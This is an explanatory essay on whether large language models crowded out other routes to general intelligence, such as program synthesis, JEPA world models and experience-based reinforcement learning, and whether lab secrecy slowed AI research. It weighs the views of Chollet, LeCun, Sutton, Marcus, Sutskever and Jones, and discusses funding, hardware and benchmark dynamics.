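# Did large language models crowd out other paths to general intelligence, and did secrecy slow the field?

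## What is the claim, and who makes it?

On 11 June 2024 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had "basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", and guessed five to ten. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability. He said this was because OpenAI had caused a "complete closing down of frontier research publishing" and set off hype that drew people and money into large language models, the technology inside ChatGPT, at the expense of everything else.

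In *Francois Chollet*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet about a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, Chollet's set of puzzle tests for AI. Chollet was launching the prize that day with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier. Knoop complained that the papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini left out the technical details, although open sharing had produced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He said that closing up research is a bet that individual labs will have the next breakthrough "and not the ecosystem". Chollet made his statement right after this, as an aside (1:06:08 in the transcript), and did not explain how he arrived at five to ten years.

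The remark was still being quoted on 3 October 2026, when Afifi-Sabet (2026) published *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* on the news site TechRadar. The headline mentions the industry's "overindulgence in large language models" but omits the complaint about publishing.

### Why Chollet called language models an "off-ramp"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving such a model with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) without changing the basic method. Prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation used in training, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same fraction. This pattern, which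 researchers call a scaling law, makes scaling attractive because a company can estimate how well a bigger model will predict text before paying for it.

Chollet accepts that bigger models do better on most tests, but he disputes what the tests measure. He defines AGI as a system that can take on any problem and master it quickly from very little data, as people do. He argues that no set of existing skills is enough for this, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing.

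In the interview, Patel read out a school maths problem from a benchmark on which models then scored about 95%: in a class of 30, a fifth are twelve years old, a third are thirteen and a tenth are eleven, so how many are some other age? Patel thought that finding the answer (11) took reasoning. Chollet replied that a model can store a template for this kind of problem, retrieve it and fill in the numbers. He used the word "intelligence" only for putting together a new solution when no template fits. An LLM in ordinary use in 2024 had frozen parameters and learned nothing lasting from its tasks. On his account, scaling therefore gave it more templates while "not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit".

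This is why Chollet calls large language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, though one that leads to useful products. Patel had a decent counterexample. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. Chollet answered that a model able to adapt like that should find ARC's much simpler puzzles easy, and the models of the time did not. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a truly novel task. He would still keep deep learning, and his preferred design uses neural networks to guide an automatic search for short programs.

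### Four claims in one statement

Chollet's statement bundles together four claims:

1. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, stopped publishing their research.
2. OpenAI caused them to stop.
3. Attention and money moved from other approaches to LLMs.
4. AGI will arrive later as a result.

Each claim could be true or false without settling the others. Labs may have stopped publishing for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI. Once a model is worth billions, its owner has a motive to keep its methods private, whichever lab did so first. Chollet's word "single-handedly" therefore rests on a guess about what Google and the other labs would otherwise have done.

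Chollet's complaint about money was that "all these new resources" were going to LLMs. But if the success of LLMs attracted the new money, other approaches may have lost share without losing any funding. Suppose a field spends 100 in total, including 20 on program search. If the total grows to 1,000 and program search gets 30, its share falls from 20% to 3% while its budget rises by half.

Research could also have narrowed without delaying AGI. If LLMs are the shortest route, concentrating on them makes AGI arrive sooner. If the neglected approaches would have failed, neglecting them caused no delay. Narrowing delays AGI by years only if at least one neglected approach is necessary for AGI or would lead to it sooner, and that approach is slow to revive once people return to it. AGI could also be delayed without narrowing, for instance if labs waste years rediscovering each other's unpublished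 results.

Chollet's two reasons are in slight tension. If LLMs are an off-ramp from the path to AGI, hiding how to build them should delay AGI very little. The reasons fit together only if labs also hide things that matter beyond LLMs. Chollet gave a possible example when he said that the big labs had tried ARC and published nothing because their results were bad. Withholding such results would keep researchers from learning where LLMs fail, and so help to keep them all working on LLMs.

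His evidence for the delay was a recollection. He said that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. That depends heavily on what counts as progress, and anyone who measures it by what AI systems can do will see the years since very differently.

### Critics who share part of the view

Several prominent researchers make related claims. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus object to LLMs themselves as a route to human-level intelligence, while Ilya Sutskever and Llion Jones mostly object to everyone pursuing the same approach.

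LeCun comes closest to Chollet's whole position. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 after more than a decade as its chief AI scientist. In a New York Times article of January 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, he described a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for approaches with more long-term promise. He said LLMs are not a path "to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence" because they cannot plan ahead and their mistakes pile up over long tasks. He also argued that secrecy slows progress: "If everyone is open, the field as a whole progresses faster." But he spread the blame across several companies, including Meta, that want an edge over rivals or worry about dangerous uses.

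LeCun's explanation of the herd is more specific than Chollet's talk of hype. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating. He also granted that LLMs are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. His alternative is the world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action so that a system can plan. Brown University (2026) reported that AMI Labs, his new company, had raised over $1 billion to pursue it. That is far less than the hundreds of billions that LeCun says the industry has staked on LLMs, but it suggests that by 2026 a famous dissenter could raise money. Subbarao Kambhampati, a veteran AI researcher at Arizona State University, agreed in the Times article that current systems will not lead to true intelligence,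 but added that LeCun's methods are unproven.

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes), thinks LLMs start in the wrong place. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, recorded in September 2025, he called AI a field "subject to bandwagons and fashions". He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it has no goal and does not adjust when events surprise it. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was slightly more generous and put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He called them both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that methods that scale with computation beat those that rely on human knowledge. LLMs scaled very well by absorbing the internet, but he thinks the finite supply of human writing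 will hold them back.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, told Communications of the ACM that venture capitalists only want to invest in LLMs and that there is "no oxygen left for anything else", nearly the same image Chollet uses. He attributed this to crowd psychology. He named Google DeepMind as an exception. Its protein-structure system AlphaFold, which Marcus counts as a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, had just led to a Nobel Prize. In April 2026, Marcus wrote that if he had another trillion dollars to spend, he would rather put it into new hybrid approaches than into more LLMs.

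Sutton, Marcus and LeCun disagree about what LLMs have displaced. Sutton says his essay was in good part a reaction to symbolic AI, the tradition that Marcus wants to bring back in hybrid form. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data. If only one of them is right, whatever the other two programmes lost set back AGI only indirectly, if at all.

Sutskever's criticism carries a different weight because he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it bet on scaling. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and left a world with more companies than ideas. He was objecting to sameness, and he still called the recipe behind LLMs a breakthrough and said of one hard technical problem that there is "nothing deep learning can't do". He dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020–2025 and thought research was already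 opening up again, "just with big computers".

Sutskever also doubted that new ideas need the largest budgets. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. That weakens the claim that LLMs left rival approaches with too few resources to get started. Patel pointed out that everyone began building on the transformer only after researchers had shown that it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a shortage of money might still hold back a promising idea later, when it needs a convincing demonstration. Sutskever was himself an example of the field's secrecy. When asked why people learn so much more efficiently than models, he said he had many opinions, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

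Jones, one of the eight inventors of the transformer and now chief technology officer of the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, is the mildest of the five. At a TED event in October 2025, he said he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, VentureBeat reported. He asked whether researchers on million-dollar salaries feel free to try wild ideas, or feel pressure to prove their worth and go for "the low hanging fruit". He called for more exploration and open sharing of findings, even if that meant losing some competitive advantage. But MUFG, the Japanese banking group, quotes him as insisting that he has not "suddenly become anti-Transformer" and still sees enormous value in the research. He expects a breakthrough to provide a far more efficient way to get there.

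Of the people quoted here, only Chollet holds OpenAI alone responsible and puts a number on the years lost. LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Jones all help run companies whose prospects depend on there being something better than LLMs. That doesn't make them wrong, and people who sell LLMs have the opposite interest.

### The case for the language-model path

Defenders of LLMs say the field converged on them simply because the method worked. Sutskever's account supports them on this point. He said scaling gave companies a low-risk way to invest because they knew that more data and computation would yield a better model, whereas paying researchers to "come up with something" carries no such assurance. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of new models, answered LeCun in the Times article. He said that models do make mistakes but can now try many options before settling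 on an answer, and that "progress is not slowing down".

A stronger version of the claim is that LLMs are the path to AGI, or a large part of it. Few people who believe this think that scaling alone is enough. In 2024, Patel told Chollet about friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They thought that training on text gives a model a library of useful representations, and that the missing pieces, deliberate reasoning and some reinforcement learning, would be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet thought they had it backwards and that reasoning was the hard part, while memory was easy. He said it was an empirical question which of them was right.

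Labs later added those pieces. In November 2025 Sutskever described a shift from scaling text prediction to scaling reinforcement learning, and he suggested, based on talk on Twitter, that reinforcement learning might already be using more of the computation. This makes "everyone is just doing LLMs" harder to interpret than it was in 2024. A model that has learned by trial and error to reason at length before it answers has some of what Chollet said was missing. His critics can count this as a success for the LLM path, while he can count it as the field adopting search and adaptation later than it might have.

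Patel argued to Sutton that learning by trial and error needs some successes to reward, and that a model first trained to imitate human text will get some answers right from the start. Models built this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of axioms but has to learn consequences in the physical world from experience. He also said that people who begin with human knowledge have, in practice, always become stuck in it.

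Patel later returned to the argument on his own on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared LLMs to fossil fuels, which he said were not a dead end for civilisation even though they are not renewable. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision. If he is right, the rush into LLMs was also the quickest way to the approaches it displaced, and OpenAI brought AGI closer.

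## Which other approaches are said to have been neglected?

Critics mostly name three alternatives to LLMs: program synthesis (Chollet), world models (LeCun) and agents that learn from their own experience (Sutton). Evolutionary and brain-inspired methods come up less often. The basic ideas all predate ChatGPT, and researchers had built working systems using each of the main three before it appeared.

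Any of these methods could either replace the LLM as the part that learns and holds knowledge, or add to it, for example as a training stage or a way of checking answers. The distinction matters for Chollet's claim because it is hard to say that labs crowded out a method they now use inside their main product, though they may still have crowded out the version that works without an LLM.

### Program synthesis

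Program synthesis searches automatically for a short program that explains a few examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. It builds the program from a given set of basic operations, called primitives, and the program can then run on new inputs. Flash Fill in Excel, which reformats a column of text, is one version. Microsoft's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* notes that Flash Fill often needs only one example to generate the right program. The main attraction of program synthesis over an LLM is that it needs so few examples, while an LLM needs a vast amount of text to learn from. The programs are also exact, and people can read them.

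Suppose there are five primitives, all of which act on a list of numbers: reverse the list, sort it from smallest to largest, drop the first number, double every number, and add one to every number. The examples are:

- [3, 1, 2] → [4, 6]
- [5, 4] → [10]
- [1, 7, 2] → [4, 14]

The search starts with the 5 one-step programs and then tries the 25 two-step programs. None of them turns [5, 4] into [10]. Of the 125 three-step programs, nine do, and six of those also get the first pair right. These six express two different rules. One is "sort, drop the first, double" and the other is "drop the first, add one, double". The third pair rules out the second rule, which would give [16, 6]. The three remaining programs all express the first rule, with the steps in a slightly different order.

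Looking for the shortest program helps avoid one that simply stores the three answers, which would fit the examples perfectly but be useless on a fourth. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) traces the formal argument to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Solomonoff gave shorter programs a higher prior probability and showed that the total expected prediction error then has a limit, set by the length of the shortest program that generates the data.

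The trouble is the number of candidates. With *p* primitives there are *p*ⁿ programs of *n* steps:

| Steps | Candidates with 5 primitives | Candidates with 50 primitives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 312.5 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 98 quadrillion |

A computer checking a million candidates a second would need about 3,100 years for the last entry. Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, calls the huge search space the main difficulty of the field. Pruning helps, but it only slows the growth of that space. For example, the search model in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) keeps only one shortest program from each group of programs that behave identically, so it would store one of the three winners above.

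Chollet proposes using a neural network to narrow the search. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* describes a design in which the network suggests promising candidates for a new problem, a symbolic search assembles them into a program, and useful pieces go into a growing library. If the network correctly predicted that the program above starts with "sort", the search would have 25 three-step candidates to check instead of 125.

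Chollet and Knoop founded a lab called Ndea to build this. Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15 and gives the lab's first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. In a later interview with Y Combinator, summarised in Summify's *François Chollet*, Chollet said Ndea wants to go further and rebuild machine learning on a new foundation. Its systems would learn the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, using a method called "symbolic descent" instead of gradient descent.

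Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network's parameters are numbers, so a tiny change in one of them produces a tiny change in the error, and the training software can calculate which way to adjust each parameter. Programs can't be adjusted this way, because there is no operation halfway between "sort" and "reverse", and changing one step can make a nearly correct program useless. Symbolic descent would need another way to find which changes improve a program. Chollet, the chief advocate of this approach, expects that if it worked, it would produce models that need much less data and generalise better, but he put the chance of success at around 10–15%.

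Some of the better evidence for symbolic search comes from a two-person project, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a system called AlexNot, which has no neural network and looks for programs that compress the data well. It solved about 13% of a public set of ARC puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, and a variant rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. These results are impressive for the price but well short of general intelligence, and Case and Danger say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

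#### How separate is it from LLMs?

Program search lacks a good sense of what to try first, and LLMs have turned out to be good at this. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests a version of this idea on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. An LLM agent plays a game, writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond, and checks the program by replaying its recorded moves. Prompts also push the agent to simplify its code. The LLM writes whatever Python seems likely to work, rather than searching through a fixed set of primitives or building up a library from one task to the next, as older systems such as DreamCoder did.

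This has the same weakness as before. A program that passes the replay matches everything the agent has seen so far but may still be wrong about what comes next, just as "drop, add one, double" matched the first two pairs above.

Ndea, Chollet's company, says that every frontier lab is starting to explore program synthesis, though most consider it "only a small component" of what AGI needs. Ndea considers it as important as deep learning, and compares its state in 2025 with that of deep learning around 2012. By this account, the labs had not ignored the method by then, but they disagreed with Ndea about how important it was. Program search guided by an LLM adds to the existing approach. Far fewer people appear to be working on the new foundation that Chollet described later, which is an alternative to that approach.

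### World models that predict in an abstract space

LeCun wants machines to learn from watching the world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from video by turning each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicting the next embedding. The more obvious method is to predict the next frame pixel by pixel, but LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that nobody could predict and that rarely matter, such as the exact texture of a carpet. The embedding is meant to keep what is useful for prediction, such as where a cup is, and drop the rest.

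Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give one of the simplest versions; LeCun is a co-author. An encoder turns the frame at time *t* into an embedding *z*ₜ. A predictor takes *z*ₜ and the action that the robot is about to perform, and outputs a guess *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ at the next embedding. Training minimises:

loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(*Z*)

The first term is the squared distance between the guess and the real next embedding. With this term alone, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, and the predictor would always be right without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it. The second term prevents it here by projecting a batch of embeddings (*Z*) onto 1,024 random directions and penalising the model unless the values along each direction form a bell curve. Identical embeddings would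 incur a large penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

To use the model, someone supplies a picture of the goal, such as a block in the right place, and the encoder turns that into an embedding too. The planner then uses the model to predict the result of each action sequence in a batch, keeps those with predicted results closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions, looks again and replans. An ordinary LLM has no separate step for comparing the predicted results of different actions before choosing one.

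Some evidence suggests that predicting embeddings is the right choice. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study that examined the internal workings of video models and found that training them to predict, rather than to reconstruct the picture, made their embeddings informative about actions. The survey also notes a drawback, that the predictions are vectors, which people cannot read or watch.

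#### The best results so far

In June 2025, *V-JEPA 2* showed that a model trained on internet video needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to control an arm in new surroundings. The arm could pick up and move objects, with a person supplying the intermediate goals.

The largest test came in October 2026, when Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot (*RoboJEPA*, 2026). On a real arm, bigger models did better at grasping, lifting, and picking up and placing objects. The smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could solve the object-handling tasks that required longer-range planning.

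Zholus and colleagues' most interesting result for the crowding-out question is a scaling law. Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew, and the curve let them forecast the quality of models well beyond those they had fitted it to. Success at planning also improved. They say that the lack of such a law had been slowing the field. LLM developers had one by 2020, years before anyone could forecast the return on a bigger robot world model, so a company could have preferred LLMs without being swayed by herd instinct or hype.

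Still, these tasks are short, and the model is given a picture of the goal. A robot that can move a cup to a marked spot has a far narrower range of abilities than a person or an LLM. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reviewed new preprints from LeCun's circle and concluded that they supported the JEPA idea but that current models "stay brittle". One of LeCun's main objections to LLMs, that their mistakes pile up over long tasks, also applies to JEPAs. Maes and colleagues say that prediction errors accumulate as the model looks further ahead, which is why their robot keeps stopping to replan. Zholus and colleagues reduce the problem by training the model on its own earlier predictions, so that it learns to handle imperfect inputs. LLM developers have remedies too, such as having the model check its work.

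#### How separate is it from LLMs?

JEPAs are the clearest case of a rival to language models as a base for general intelligence. They use different data and a different training objective, and they don't produce words. But *LeWorldModel* uses transformers for both its encoder and its predictor, and *RoboJEPA* uses one for its predictor. JEPAs are therefore a real alternative for people who object that AI consists of predicting text, but not for people who are tired of transformers and of making them bigger.

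JEPAs can also be combined with LLMs. *V-JEPA 2* reports that an LLM can use the output of the model's video encoder to answer questions about what happens in a clip. If that turns out to be the main use of JEPAs, LeCun's approach will have improved LLMs without replacing them.

A different technology does not guarantee open research either. LeCun has argued that openness speeds up the whole field, but his company AMI Labs is a leading example of secrecy about world models, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. By contrast, Meta, his former employer, released the *RoboJEPA* models and code.

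### Agents that learn from experience

Sutton, like LeCun, argues from how small children learn, but he emphasizes action, whereas LeCun's example is a child who mostly watches. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes Sutton showing a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys to make the point that people generate new knowledge by doing things.

Sutton set out the programme with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement and that agents should generate their own data by acting. Such an agent takes in observations and rewards, and outputs actions. It learns which actions lead to more reward over the long run, and often also learns a world model that predicts what its actions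 will do.

Many systems already fit that loose description, so the essay's specific requirements are more informative. One is that an agent should keep learning, as an animal does, from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years.

Another proposal is that an agent's rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. LLM developers often pay people to judge which of two answers is better. Silver and Sutton object that these judges are guessing at results they have not seen, so an agent cannot discover a good idea that the judges fail to appreciate. In their example, an expert can rate a cake recipe, or somebody can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty, and only the second reward depends on what happened. They want users to influence the rewards, so that agents do not pursue a single number regardless of what people want. A user might ask to get fitter, a neural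 network would choose a mix of signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would correct the mix.

Learning from experience is meant to let machines go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained 300 years ago on human reasoning. It would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed to run experiments to get further.

#### What it has achieved

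The best-known evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. But games have clear rules and an unambiguous winner. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this generation never moved from simulations to open-ended reality, and that the field turned to LLMs because they could do many more things. They say the field "largely discarded" the methods of experience-based learning in the process, and illustrate this with a chart of the share of its effort going into reinforcement learning. They label the chart a sketch, and it reflects the impression of two insiders rather than measured data.

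Their leading newer example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using proof-checking software to determine which were valid. In 2024 it performed at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The thousand-to-one ratio of generated proofs to human-based ones supports their argument about where the data will come from, but AlphaProof needed the human proofs to get started, a point Patel pressed on Sutton.

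According to onepercentrule's *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, Silver has also said that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, and that it beat every one designed by people. If that holds up widely, it is a good example of a machine finding something that people had missed. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the programme.

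#### How separate is it from LLMs?

Reinforcement learning has been neglected less than the other two approaches, because it is now behind the reasoning LLMs too, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out. A coding model that learns by running its programs and checking whether they work is rewarded for the consequences of its actions, at least in that small world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the change they want "may have already started" within LLMs, and they quote the Chinese lab DeepSeek on a model that developed problem-solving strategies after being given only the right incentives. If reasoning models count, frontier LLMs are the best result of learning by trial and error.

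Sutton is more favorable to LLMs in the essay than in interviews. He and Silver want to combine AlphaZero's self-discovery with the breadth that came from human data, and they agree that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. This is closer to Patel's view that LLMs lead to experience-based AI than to Chollet's view that they lead away from AGI.

But several of the ideas have been absorbed only partly or not at all. Silver and Sutton say that training with human judges let developers skip value functions, which estimate how much reward lies ahead, and reduced the need for exploration. They also want agents that can plan over months and never stop learning. A reasoning LLM can keep notes, but its parameters are typically still frozen after training, so it falls short of the lifelong learning they have in mind.

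Even with more funding, the programme would also be limited by the time it takes to gain experience in the physical world. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, however capable the agent that designed it. Silver and Sutton welcome this limit because it might slow runaway self-improvement, but it also makes it doubtful that an early switch to real-world experience would have produced AGI quickly.

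### Evolution, brain-inspired and other designs

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate solutions, change them at random, and let the best-scoring ones produce the next generation. They don't need a slope to follow, so they suit programs. In the number-list example, "reverse, drop the first, double" gets the second pair right and the last number of the first pair, so it scores fairly well. Replacing "reverse" with "sort" gives the correct rule. AlexNot uses evolutionary search this way. Chollet said genetic algorithms, the classic form of the idea, might yield breakthroughs if they received resources like those spent on current methods.

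This approach, too, has an LLM version. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes the variations and separate software scores them. Random changes usually break a program, so using a model that makes sensible changes avoids many failed attempts.

The term "brain-inspired" covers very different approaches. Spiking networks imitate the brief pulses that real neurons send, mainly in the hope of using less energy. AlexNot borrows from a theory in cognitive science about how separate processes in the mind share information. Neither has a result that would make it an obvious candidate for AGI. This may be because they don't work well enough or because hardly anyone has tried them at scale, and the record doesn't show which.

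Other designs replace only the transformer. State-space models, for example, carry forward a compressed summary of the text so far, whereas a transformer looks back at all of it. This can greatly reduce the computation needed to process long documents. But most of these models still learn by predicting text, so they would be LLMs with a different architecture. They offer the alternative to transformers that Llion Jones wants, but do little to address Sutton's or LeCun's concerns.

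### Which complaints survive?

The simplest complaint, that the labs dropped search and reinforcement learning, is out of date. It was fair for the first years after ChatGPT, and Silver and Sutton give specific examples. By 2026 both methods were part of how the leading models learn and work.

The combined systems leave Sutton's objection to the starting point almost entirely unanswered, because they all start with a network trained to imitate human text and then use the other method to improve it. This order might be the most practical, but it might also create patterns of reasoning that later training never fully removes. A comparison would need a system that learns mainly from its own experience, with resources like those of a frontier LLM, and nobody has published one.

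The complaint that LLMs don't learn on the job also still holds, but the alternatives haven't solved the problem either. *RoboJEPA* and *LeWorldModel* also keep their parameters fixed while they plan. It was only in November 2026 that NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a world model, by LeCun and three colleagues, that adjusts while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected. Lifelong learning remains unsolved across the field, so its absence from LLMs is weak evidence that some other approach had the solution and lost its funding.

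Chollet's point about efficiency is harder to dismiss. Program search can find an exact rule from three examples, with almost no computing power, when it has the right primitives. The difficulty is choosing them. Ndea's *February 2026 Podcast Recap* (2026) says the real challenge is "making the right parts of the search space searchable at all", and LLMs currently do this by drawing on a huge store of human code. Chollet would like a system that builds its own store from far less data. The field has hardly tried this at scale, so his complaint that it remains untested stands.

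A weaker version of Sutskever and Jones's worry about sameness still holds. LLM research is more varied than the label suggests, but the alternatives are also less distinct from it, since the leading world models are transformers that improve with scale. This makes it hard to measure how much the field has narrowed. For example, a paper on using trial and error to train an LLM to write programs could count as LLM research, reinforcement learning or program synthesis, and the field will look narrow or varied depending on how such papers are classified.

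## How can one successful approach crowd out others?

LLMs crowd out another approach if that approach gets fewer resources than it would have without them. This can happen because both need something scarce, such as experienced researchers. It can also happen because each person who works on LLMs makes them easier and more rewarding for the next person to work on, while the alternatives don't improve. The second process is more worrying because it can keep a field on an inferior path even if everyone in it chooses sensibly.

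### Money, computing power and people

New investment in LLMs doesn't necessarily take money from other approaches, but they compete directly when a funder has a fixed budget. If a government panel can fund only ten projects, adding one on LLMs means rejecting another, such as a proposal on program synthesis.

Computing power is harder to expand quickly, and companies have most of it. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics are getting "priced out".

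Many researchers told Ahmed that they had given up on certain lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with companies, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, which reposts a Financial Times article. But the article's main example of work that academics could no longer do is building a model like GPT-4. A professor who can't afford to compete on LLMs has a reason to try something cheaper, so this shortage could encourage university work on alternatives to LLMs as well as discourage it.

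Whether a successful approach crowds out an alternative depends on how much computing the alternative needs before it looks promising. Training for the harder tasks in *RoboJEPA* took about 10²² operations. A modern data-centre chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or around $20,000 at $3 an hour. A university group could afford that, but probably not the dozens of failed runs that come before a good one.

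Experienced researchers are the scarcest input, since training one takes about a decade. Ahmed and colleagues report that about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. The number of faculty hired by AI companies rose eightfold from 2006. When a professor leaves, the university also loses the students that professor would have trained, so the effect on a small subfield can last for years.

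These figures, however, stop before ChatGPT. They show that companies were drawing people out of universities, but not that LLMs were drawing people out of other approaches. Many of those who left worked on something other than LLMs. For example, David Silver's group at DeepMind built AlphaGo, and LeCun's group at Meta developed the first JEPAs. The figures support the crowding-out claim only together with a later change inside the companies, when managers moved staff and chips to LLMs.

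Companies also influence people who never work for them. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as those without. Some of that gap presumably exists because company research has more resources, but the citations may still influence which topics PhD students choose.

### Hardware, software and benchmarks

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images, do many of these multiplications at once. The transformer suits them very well because it can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas the networks it replaced had to process them one after another.

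Sara Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than their rivals. Her modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that was meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. In 2019, two Google researchers found that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. A researcher who compared capsules with a standard network on those chips would therefore have been using hardware that suited only the standard network.

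An approach that has lost out can't easily get a chip designed for it. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says the investment pays off only if demand lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have a market. This makes those methods cheaper to run, so more people use them.

But this affects the three main alternatives to LLMs differently. JEPAs rely on the same matrix multiplications as LLMs, so the chips that companies bought for LLMs suit them too. Reinforcement learning needs both neural networks and simulators. Symbolic program search suits GPUs least, because each candidate program may follow a different series of steps. It runs on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful, but it gained much less from the improvement in AI chips.

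*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that specialised chips might hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps. This example is weaker than capsules, because text diffusion models usually consist of matrix multiplications as well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) also points out that researchers can influence chip design, for instance by writing software for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which creates a market for it.

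Software works in a similar way, at a much lower cost. Somebody who wants to try a small change to a transformer can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a library that handles the training. Somebody with a new kind of program search may have to write most of the tools first. Neural-network researchers once had the same problem. Hooker describes how AI students until the 1990s learned LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules, while people who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to work in lower-level languages. LeCun co-wrote one of the early tools that made neural networks easier to build.

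Reviewers and benchmarks can also steer researchers toward the approach that is already successful. A reviewer can quickly see that a paper raises the score on a familiar test by one point. A new approach usually starts well behind, and the argument for it depends on what it might do after years of work. AlexNot's ARC score, for example, looks poor in a table of results unless the table also shows how little each attempt cost. It is hard to know how many good papers have been lost this way, because nobody sees the ones researchers decided not to write. Benchmarks can also encourage new approaches, which is partly why Chollet and Knoop offered their ARC prize.

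### Why self-interest does not lead everyone to the same method

Too many people are already working on the most popular approach, which gives an ambitious researcher an obvious reason to avoid it. The previous account leaves this out.

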